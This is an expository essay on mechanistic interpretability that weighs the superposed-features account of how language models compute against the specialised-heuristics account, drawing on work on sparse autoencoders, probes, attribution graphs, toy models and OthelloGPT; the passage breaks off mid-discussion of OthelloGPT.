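# Whether language models work by superposed features or by collections of specialised heuristics

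## What is in dispute: what a language model stores and how it computes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Its developers write the training procedure, and training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers it uses to compute those probabilities. So nobody designs the method the trained model uses to make a verb agree with its subject or add 86 to 77, and in most cases nobody knows what it is. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into breaking the model into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess, the same steps that apply to an engine or a piece of software.

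Researchers disagree about what a language model's parts are. Some think they are *features*, properties of the text that the model represents as directions in a space of numbers, with far more directions than the space has dimensions. Others think they are *heuristics*, narrow rules learned from the training data, whose small effects add up to an answer.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for each token of the text. The vector starts out as a fixed entry for that token and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two things from it, an attention output $a$ and an MLP output $m$, and adds both back in:

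$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

The running total $r$ is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the view of a transformer as many parts that read from and write to one shared stream. Layers only add to the stream, so what an early layer writes stays available to every later one unless something else cancels or obscures it. An *activation* is the vector of numbers the model holds at one layer and one token position while it processes a text.

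Attention moves information between positions. Each *attention head* gives a weight to every token so far, then adds a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions to the vector at the current position. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to be "does" and not "do", because it agrees with "athlete", several tokens back, and not with the nearer plural "managers". To predict the right verb, the model needs at least one head to carry forward the information that "athlete" is singular.

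The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of *neurons*, and each does something simple. Leaving out constant terms, the block's output is

$$m = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the vector coming in, $k_i$ is the pattern that neuron $i$ looks for, and $f$ is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. If $x$ lines up with $k_i$, the neuron fires, and the block adds the fixed vector $v_i$ in proportion. Read a pattern, write a vector. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, illustrate this with a neuron that fires on text describing a period of time and ending in "a", and writes a vector that favours "while" as the next word. Among the real neurons they examined, one in layer 13 fired on text that breaks off inside a time range ("between 3 pm and 7"), and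 one in layer 16 on text about television shows. Newer models mostly use *gated* neurons, which multiply two such readings together and can come out negative. The description survives if one counts each gated neuron as two, one per sign, as Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, do.

At the end, the model turns the last residual vector into one score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Experimenters often track the difference between two logits, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The parents", because it measures in one number how strongly the model favours one token over the other.

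A layer's output usually depends on many neurons together. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the token with the highest score in a layer's combined output did not have the highest score in any single neuron's output.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons are the obvious parts to start from, since they are already built into the architecture, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Vision models and animal brains also have polysemantic neurons, and Sharkey and colleagues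 note that attention heads have the same problem.

Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons, collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each most strongly, and asked graduate students to find patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. This average is not a count of unrelated meanings, because the patterns could overlap. For example, one neuron's texts were about the military and also ended in "base" or "bases".

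The best-known explanation for why training would produce a neuron that responds to both citations and Korean is *superposition*. The model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. But a neuron could also respond to several features without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example that starts with two features stored on two neurons, one each, and rotates the arrangement by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the two directions are still at right angles, so they don't overlap.

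Bricken and colleagues describe a second route, which needs only one neuron. Suppose the text is always in one of four equally likely situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token, and the neuron can only be on or off.

- If it fires for A alone, the model is certain in case A and guesses among three tokens otherwise. The average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$.
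- If it fires for A and B together, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

Training prefers the second, mixed neuron. So a polysemantic neuron is not, by itself, evidence for superposition.

Most of the field seems to have given up on neurons too soon. For some years, researchers took polysemanticity as reason enough to replace neurons with learned units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the *circuit*, the subset of components that carries out a task, behind subject–verb agreement in the model Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 MLP neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, which is as compact as circuits built from learned units. Earlier results for neurons were worse partly because many comparisons used the coordinates of the vector that the MLP block writes out. Arora and colleagues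 got circuits about a hundred times smaller by using the neurons' own firing strengths.

Even a short list of neurons may be hard to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well one can tell the texts that activate one neuron from those that activate others, and compared the scores with those for the features of *transcoders*, small networks with rarely active units, trained to imitate an MLP block. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations, but noticeably less so across their whole range, because their weaker activations were less clear in meaning.

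### The instruments

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most variation, and so on. For example, a researcher can collect a model's activations for the names of the seven days of the week, plot them on the first two directions, and check whether they form a ring. PCA needs no labels, but its results depend heavily on which activations are included.

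A *linear probe* needs labelled examples. Researchers might collect activations from French and English sentences, then fit a weighted sum of the activations' entries that is high for French. If the sum also works on new sentences, a linear readout can recover the language from the activation. This is a correlation, and the model itself may never compute that sum or anything like it.

*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) look for directions without being told what to look for. An SAE is a small network that takes an activation $x$ and tries to rebuild it from a learned dictionary of directions $d_i$:

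$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, and $f_i(x)$, which is never negative, is the strength of the $i$-th dictionary entry, or *latent*. The dictionary is usually much larger than the activation has dimensions, so there are endless ways to rebuild any given $x$. Training picks among them by minimising

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises total latent strength and pushes most latents to exactly zero. Bricken and colleagues trained such networks on 8 billion activations from a layer with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. The hope is that separate latents will fire on Korean and on citations where one neuron had fired on both.

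Suppose an activation is (3, 3). A dictionary with one direction along each axis needs both latents at strength 3, for a total of 6. A dictionary with a unit-length diagonal direction needs one latent at about 4.24. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty, so if the two coordinates often rise together, the penalty favours giving the combination its own latent. The loss does not measure whether the model treats the combination as one thing. Later designs change the penalty or fix the number of active latents, but they still trade accuracy against sparsity.

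The instruments so far only look. The rest interfere.

*Ablation* removes a component's effect by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. To test the 200-neuron circuit, Arora and colleagues replaced every neuron outside it with that neuron's average and measured how much of the gap between "are" and "is" survived. They call this score faithfulness, and it is 0 for the model with everything ablated and 1 for the intact model. They also ablated only the circuit, which should leave a score near 0 if the circuit is good.

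*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher can save some neurons' values while the model processes "The parents", then insert them while it processes "The parent". If the model's preferred verb changes from "is" to "are", those neurons encode whether the subject is singular or plural, or something that tracks this in these sentences.

In *steering*, researchers change an activation in a chosen way and observe the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues studied how a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons that map the city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answer.

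### Variables and functions

On the superposition account, each property of the text that a model tracks, or feature, has its own direction, and an activation is roughly a sum of the directions for the features present, each scaled by how strongly its feature holds. At any moment the text has only a few of the many properties that a model could usefully track, such as being in French, mentioning a dog or being inside a quotation. Because so few features are active at once, their directions can overlap and the model can still tell them apart most of the time. The MLP layers then take some features as input and output others. A variant of the account keeps the sums but lets a feature occupy two or more dimensions, as the days of the week would if they were arranged in a ring.

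In the heuristics account, each layer of a model applies many heuristics, and later layers build on their outputs. The blog post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from the training data. When a model adds two numbers, for example, one heuristic might favour answers between 150 and 180 if the sum lies in that range. No single rule like this can add, but enough of them can together single out the correct sum if each is right slightly more often than not. Neural networks do learn shortcuts of this kind. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify a fish partly by the fingers of the fisherman holding it.

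The two accounts hardly contradict each other. Olah's informal note of June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network to a compiled program whose source code is lost. The parameters are the program, the activations are its memory, and features are its variables. A line such as `y = x + 5` means nothing until one knows what `x` and `y` stand for, and they get their meaning from the operations that use them. The superposed-features account is mainly about the variables, and the heuristics account is mainly about the operations. For example, a model could store the approximate size of a sum as a feature, and both accounts would be true of a few neurons that responded to that feature by raising the logits for 150 to 180.

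The two sides disagree about whether features or heuristics are basic. Olah calls finding the variables "arguably" the central task of the field, while the post on heuristics proposes making heuristics, instead of features, the fundamental object of study. If features are basic, someone who finds the right ones should be able to describe the computation briefly, as a few clean operations on those variables. If heuristics are basic, the explanation will be a long list of rules whichever variables are chosen, and the "features" will be whatever mixtures the rules happen to use.

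Neither hypothesis means much unless its key term is defined precisely. Olah admits that "feature" is hard to define. If any function of the input counts, a detector for "car or cat" is as valid a feature as a detector for cars, and every network has as many features as anyone wants to find. "Simple function" has the same weakness, since enough small rules can reproduce any behaviour. Only versions that specify which features or rules a model uses, and what they do, can be tested against evidence.

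### How much a finding proves

The methods support claims of very different strength, and much of the disagreement over the two accounts comes from treating weak results as strong ones. Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels.

| Level | What the claim asserts |
|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the property from the activation better than a guess made without it |
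| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind, such as a linear one, reads it to a stated accuracy |
| L3, identification | The analysis has recovered the feature's actual direction, up to sign and scale |
| L4, functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation |
| L5, causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
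| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions that it was not fitted to |

They warn that the levels are not a ladder on which each step implies the ones below. For most disputes about the shape of activations a coarser scale will do, with three grades:

1. A decoder can read the property from activations.
2. Changing the property changes the output.
3. An identified computation takes the property as its input.

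The first grade covers L1 to L3. The second covers L4 and the weaker part of L5, where an intervention works but nobody has traced the path by which it has its effect. The third requires the rest of L5 and, ideally, L6.

If PCA shows the weekdays arranged in a ring, and a probe can read the day from the position on it, that is the first grade of evidence, but the model might never use the ring. If an experimenter moves an activation from Monday's place to Thursday's, and the answer to "two days from now" changes from Wednesday to Saturday, that is the second grade. This evidence is much better, but it doesn't show whether the model rotates a point around a circle or looks the answer up using seven separate rules, one for each day, because either mechanism would respond to the move. The third grade requires identifying the neurons or heads that read the position and showing that their output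 depends on the angle as the proposed computation requires.

Failure to find a feature is also weak evidence that a model doesn't represent it. Shi and colleagues describe a case where two rarely active features share a single dimension. The best linear readout recovers half the variance of each, however rare they are, while a readout with one ReLU step approaches perfect recovery as they become rarer. An experimenter using only a linear probe would report that both features are poorly represented, even though the kind of simple non-linear step an ordinary MLP neuron performs could read them almost without error.

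## The case for superposed features

If a model's residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide and every feature needs a direction at right angles to all the others, the model can represent only 4,096 features. The superposition hypothesis is that models learn to represent more features than this by using directions that overlap. This works only if there are enough directions that overlap very little and if few features are active at once.

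### Why there is room

Shi and colleagues write an activation $h$ with $m$ dimensions as a sum over $d$ features, where $d$ is larger than $m$:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\, w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is its value, which is zero on most texts. The simplest way to read a feature is to take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If all the directions have length 1, this gives

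$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The first term is the value to be recovered, and the rest is interference. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition in which a set of features is in superposition if each direction overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder can still recover every feature to within a stated error. Without the recovery condition, the claim would be trivial, because even a plane can contain a million directions if they don't have to be told apart.

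A space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ directions exactly at right angles to each other, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with $m$. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, because their dot product is a sum of many small positive and negative terms that mostly cancel. Its typical size is $1/\sqrt{m}$, or about 0.016 when $m$ is 4,096.

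Such small overlaps are tolerable only if few features are active at once. If $k$ other features are active at strength 1 and their overlaps have random signs, the interference is typically around $\sqrt{k/m}$. With 100 active features that is about 0.16, which is small next to a signal of 1, but with a million it is about 16, far larger than the signal. A ReLU with a small negative bias helps further by setting many of the weak false readings to zero.

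Those are typical errors. A guarantee for every possible combination of $k$ active features requires a larger width. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that this width must grow almost as fast as $k^2$ if a single fixed linear map reads out all the features.

### Two features in one dimension

A model can store two rare features in one dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It reads the first feature as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$.

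| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Stored $h$ | First feature as read | Second feature as read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong, and it occurs with probability $p^2$. If each feature is active 1% of the time, the readout fails on one input in 10,000. Giving the whole dimension to the first feature and always treating the second as absent would fail on one input in 100. The expected squared error, summed over both features, is $2p^2$ for sharing the dimension and $p$ for dropping one feature. Sharing therefore has the smaller error whenever $p$ is below one half, and at 1% its error is fifty times smaller.

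The same setup gives the limit of one half for linear readouts. The variance of $h$ is twice that of $f_1$, because half of it comes from $f_2$, so the squared correlation between $f_1$ and $h$ is exactly one half. A linear readout falls short because the first feature is absent at both $h = 0$ and $h = -1$, but a straight line that rises between 0 and 1 must fall by the same amount between 0 and −1. The ReLU readout instead recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, about 99% at $p = 1\%$.

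The example also depends on the features being independent. The bad row would come up more often if the two tended to occur together, and sharing would do no harm if they never did.

### The polygons of the toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training finds such arrangements without help. They generated artificial data in which each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Then they trained a small network to squeeze the features $x$ into fewer dimensions and rebuild them:

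$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction, and the network uses $W$ both to store features and to read them back. The experimenters made the features themselves, so they could check exactly what the network had stored, which nobody can do for a language model.

With 20 features of decreasing importance and 5 dimensions, the model without a ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU model did the same when the features were never zero. As features were zero more often, it stored more of them, at first by placing less important features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions along the same dimension. In experiments with two features and one dimension, the second feature was either dropped, stored opposite the first, or given the dimension to itself, and the changes between these outcomes looked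 abrupt.

A larger run had 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature got:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature with no overlaps scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. As the experimenters varied the sparsity, the scores clustered at a few fractions that match regular shapes: 3/4 for a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions), 2/3 for a triangle, 2/5 for a pentagon, and 3/8 for a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted.

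In the triangle, three unit directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −1/2. When one feature is active at strength 1, the other two have readouts of −1/2, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the recovery is exact. When two are active at strength 1, each has a readout of only 1/2. When all three are active at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is the same as if none were. Negative overlaps therefore cause no error when only one feature is active at a time, and training spreads the directions apart, much as electric charges on a sphere repel each other.

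Correlations between features change these shapes. Features that tend to occur together are placed at right angles if there is space, and otherwise side by side. Features that don't occur together tend to point in opposite directions.

Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and were quite likely to be partly a quirk of their model. Their caution was probably justified, since Shi and colleagues describe a related toy model with a different training objective, which favours one large shared block where the ReLU model forms small polygons. There is little reason to expect pentagons inside a language model. A language model is more likely to share the trade-off, in which more features are worth storing in the same space when features are rarer.

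### Three meanings of "linear"

The sum of scaled directions at the heart of the hypothesis often goes by the name of the *linear representation hypothesis*, and that phrase has covered several claims at once. Olah, an author of the toy-models paper, later called its definition of "linear" confusing. The occasion was Engels and colleagues' *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), and the correction appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Three claims need separating:

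- **Features are one-dimensional.** Each is a single quantity, stored along a single line.
- **Features add and scale.** If two features are present, the activation contains the sum of their vectors, and a stronger feature has a longer vector with the same direction.
- **A linear map can read them.** Some weighted sum of the activation's entries gives the feature's value, with a little noise.

Olah thinks the second matters most. If some features turned out to have several dimensions, most interpretability work could adapt, but if features did not add, researchers would be "back to the drawing board", starting with how to interpret a model's weights. Olah was unsure whether the third belongs in the definition at all.

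One of these claims can hold when another fails. In the one-dimensional example, both features lie on a line and add, but no linear map reads either of them well. Weekdays represented as a ring would violate the first claim but could still satisfy the second.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) proves that one formal version of the hypothesis corresponds to linear probing and another to steering. To unite these versions, the paper replaces the ordinary dot product with another rule for measuring lengths and angles, chosen to respect the structure of language. This complicates the claim that features are "nearly perpendicular", since two directions can be at right angles under one rule and not under another.

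### Probes for place and date

Much of the early evidence for linear features came from probes. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of places, and of dated things such as songs and films, through Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. At every layer they saved the residual stream at the last token of the name. They stacked these activations into a matrix $A$, put the true coordinates or dates into $Y$, and looked for the linear map $W$ that minimises

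$$\lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The second term discourages large weights, so a probe with thousands of adjustable numbers is less able to memorise its examples. Linear probes of this kind could recover latitude, longitude and date, and the result became a standard example of linear representation.

This result supports the third meaning of "linear" better than the first. If the activations for successive years lay along a shallow arc, a linear probe could still read off the year, because the points would keep their order when projected onto a straight line. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) returned to the same data, using 29,503 songs, books and films released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. In layer 16 of the 7-billion-parameter model, its method fits a curve to the release dates and finds several different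 functions of the date that a linear readout can predict. The activations for the year therefore had more structure than one line could hold, which the earlier probes could not show. Neither kind of probe tests whether the model uses the information.

### What sparse autoencoders found

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) follow more directly from the superposition hypothesis than probes do. If activations are sparse sums of many directions, a method that searches for sparse sums should find those directions.

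Finding the exact sparsest sum of features for an activation is computationally hard, and a network layer doesn't do it. Bricken and colleagues saw it as an advantage of SAEs that their encoder is only about as powerful as an MLP layer, because a stronger method might find features that the model itself can't access.

"Towards Monosemanticity" examines one latent of a small language model in detail. Text in Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding latents at a high value made the model write text that fitted their labels. No single neuron was equivalent to the Arabic latent. Its direction drew substantially on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracked it best responded to a mixture of non-English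 languages. Superposition would predict such a mixture, because a text is rarely in two languages at once, so languages can share neurons with little interference. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a latent whose activity correlated with the first one's at 0.91.

Bricken and colleagues say they picked the Arabic latent because it was an easy case. For a fairer test, one of them scored a sample of neurons and latents across the whole range of activation strengths, without knowing which were which. On a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. Replacing the MLP layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction with 4,096 latents, and 94.5% with 131,072.

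Such results might reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned. As a control, the team shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its latents each fired on a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The team trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some latents stood for abstract things, such as sarcasm or errors in code. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to pictures as well as mentions of the bridge, although the team had trained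 the SAE only on text. Steering with latents changed the model's output in ways that fitted the latents' labels.

The dictionaries were incomplete, leaving up to 35% of the variance unexplained. In the largest one, about 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left around 12 million active latents. SAEs have other faults, such as splitting one feature among several latents.

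In Anthropic's updates, Olah suggested that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, most of them too rare for an SAE to find. The dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street corners there, and each neighbourhood has perhaps a hundred of these. Olah's estimate assumes that each coffee shop needs its own direction. A model might instead represent a shop by combining features it already has for coffee, a neighbourhood and a street name, in which case the extra features need not exist.

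### From features to circuits

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from one to the next. *Attribution graphs* are an attempt to trace those steps for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which works roughly as follows.

1. Researchers train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a single transcoder for all of the model's MLP layers. Each unit reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.
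2. They run a prompt through the original model and freeze two things at the values they find there: where each attention head attends, and the factors by which the model rescales its activations. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one.
3. With these parts frozen, the direct effect of one unit on another is linear. If unit $s$ has activation $a_s$, its effect on unit $t$ is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct paths between them. The total input to $t$ is the sum of the effects that reach it.
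4. They remove the units and links that matter least to the output. This typically cuts the number of units by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of units often remain, and the researchers sort these by hand into groups with related meanings.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million units. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, units for Dallas activate units for Texas, which combine with units for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a weaker shortcut alongside this two-step route.

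The error terms make the graph reproduce the model's output on the prompt it was built for, whatever its units mean, so the match is not evidence for any interpretation of the units. The researchers tested their interpretations by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas units, Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas units with the California units from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

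They also studied how the model writes rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", units for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the next line, which ended in "rabbit". Steering these units changed the rhyme, but only when the team steered them at the line break. The team found such planning units in about half of the poems they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Even in those cases, they say, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The method takes attention patterns as given, so it can trace information from one word to another but can't explain why an attention head attended to that word. Errors also build up when the transcoder replaces the MLP layers without corrections. Ameisen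 and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer model, using prompts where the model's top guess was right but its confidence was below 80%. The largest transcoder gave the same top guess half the time. Anthropic has since released the tools for use on open models, and in its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), it claims only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

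The Dallas experiment is good evidence that the model has something like a variable for the US state, and that later steps use it. It is weaker evidence for superposition, because Arora and colleagues changed the answer to the same kind of question by steering small groups of ordinary neurons, without a dictionary of overlapping directions.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is appealing largely because it explains polysemantic neurons, but rotated features, the pressure to lower the loss, and chance can also produce them. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. In these networks, the random starting weights sometimes connect several features to the same neuron, and certain kinds of training pressure then keep them there.

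Some calculations also call for mixed neurons. The product of two numbers is

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$$

so a network can multiply by approximating two squares, with neurons that respond to $x + y$ or $x - y$. Someone who tested these neurons on $x$ and $y$ separately would call them polysemantic, although there are only two features and plenty of room for both.

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real language model, and the labels people give neurons are also doubtful. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the texts that most strongly activated random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for real neurons. So the objection is correct, and polysemantic neurons should count for very little in the case for superposition.

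A better argument for superposition comes from counting features. A rotation can explain why features don't line up with neurons, but it cannot fit more than 512 independent features into 512 dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained a 4,096-latent dictionary on a layer of 512 neurons, and it has about 3,600 latents, excluding those that never or almost never fired. If even one in seven of these were a separate feature of the model, the layer would hold more features than it has dimensions. But some latents may only be combinations of other features. One of the team's larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts, and the latent for "the" in a mathematics text may just combine a feature for "the" with a feature for mathematics.

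Another argument doesn't depend on dictionaries. If a model packs its features into $m$ dimensions along roughly random directions, their squared overlaps average $1/m$, so the part of the loss that comes from interference should halve each time the width doubles. Liu and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, compared this prediction with open language models of different widths. They found that the loss was inversely proportional to the width raised to the power 0.91, close to the predicted 1. They measured overlaps only at the final step, where the model turns its last vector into scores for tokens, treating each token as a feature. The comparison therefore doesn't cover the middle layers, where the SAEs found features for sarcasm and the Golden Gate Bridge.

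## The case for specialised heuristics

The fullest statement of the heuristics account is the October 2024 post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*. Its author calls it theorising, published it early to get feedback, and is unsure how fine-grained a "heuristic" should be. The post explains the term mostly by example. A heuristic can be a logical or arithmetic step, such as adding 5 to the "dog" direction when the directions for a dog's ears and a dog's snout are both active. It can also be a look-up, such as retrieving "Paris" as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The tables that turn tokens into vectors at the start, and vectors into token scores at the end, also count.

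The dog example has features as its inputs and output, so studying heuristics still involves features. On the heuristics view, though, features matter only as the inputs and outputs of heuristics, which changes what counts as a mistake. If an SAE merges "red" and "triangle" into one latent for red triangles, that is a problem for someone looking for the model's true features, but not for someone looking for heuristics, provided that the resulting explanation is faithful to the computation, complete, free of unnecessary parts and understandable to people. On this view, several different explanations of the same computation might meet these criteria.

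The post has three grades of success:

- **Weak victory.** Researchers can break any single run of the model into heuristics and closely reproduce its output from those alone. The author guesses that this would take between a thousand and a million heuristics per run, which other language models could help to sort. The list need not show what the model would do with a different input.
- **Medium victory.** Researchers know all the heuristics that the model uses for some task, in all its variations.
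- **Strong victory.** Researchers know every heuristic in the model and how they combine.

Anthropic's attribution graphs, which use features as their units, look like attempts at a weak victory. The author concedes that searching for features may be the best way to find heuristics, in which case shifting the emphasis from features to heuristics would make little practical difference.

### Where the idea comes from

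The post quotes Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who wrote about four years earlier that systems trained by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) looked like "a grab bag of heuristics that correlate well with obtaining high reward". Shah expected the heuristics to become more general as systems became more powerful, but not to separate into an objective, a world model and a search procedure. A *world model* is an internal representation of the situation that the inputs describe, such as the position in a game. The 2024 post's author, however, does think that language models have world models, probably built out of heuristics.

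Shah's remark was about behaviour. A mechanism comes from Geva and colleagues' description of MLP layers as memories. The post's own example is a layer that sees "Michael Jordan" and writes "professional basketball player" into the part of the residual stream that holds people's occupations. One neuron is enough for the simplest rules. If $a$ and $b$ are 1 when a picture has a dog's ears and a dog's snout, and 0 otherwise, then

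$$\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

is 1 only when both are present. But every ReLU neuron computes something of this form, so the account is empty unless the patterns are ones that people can understand.

### Smith's argument: circuits before features

The post takes part of its case from *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), an essay by Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. Smith separates two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version is that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, and the strong version is that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. Smith thinks the evidence for the weak version is good but does little to support the strong one, because finding many clear directions doesn't show how the rest of the network works.

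The main argument against the strong version is that it leads to a regress. Suppose a network plays legal chess, and researchers find a representation of the board in its activations. The network still has to use this internal board to compute where a knight can go, which is more or less the problem it had with the real one. Another direction might represent the rule for knights, but then some mechanism has to read that rule and apply it. Eventually there must be a mechanism that moves knights correctly without an explicit representation of the rule. Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls this kind of knowledge *tacit*. Similarly, when a chess program ranks one move above another after searching millions of continuations, the ranking comes from the whole search, and the reasons for it may not be stored in any one place.

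So circuits may be more fundamental than features, which may sometimes be, in Smith's words, "a residue of underlying tacit computation". Even a value with its own direction may be meaningless outside its circuit. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, but someone who looked for the kind of text that makes the counter equal 7 would find no pattern.

In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have been called "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, Smith asked, how does the feature understand the concept? This seems a sound objection to the hope that a complete catalogue of features would explain a model. It is a much weaker objection to superposition, because variables stored in overlapping directions can get their meaning from the circuits that use them, as in Olah's comparison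 with a compiled program.

### A network that learned Othello

The best evidence for the account comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing pieces on an 8-by-8 board. A player may move to an empty square only if a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's pieces connects it to one of the player's own. The opponent's pieces on that line then become the player's.

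OthelloGPT is an 8-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, trained on lists of random legal moves such as "C3, C4, D5". It never sees a board or the rules, but the moves it predicts are almost always legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) recounts how opinion changed about what the model had learned. Li and colleagues first looked for the colour of the piece on each square. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, while small neural networks used as probes did far better, so the model seemed to represent the board non-linearly. Nanda and colleagues then used linear probes to detect whether each piece belonged to the player about to move. These probes were right more than 99% of the time from the end of layer 4, and changing the activations along their directions changed the model's moves.

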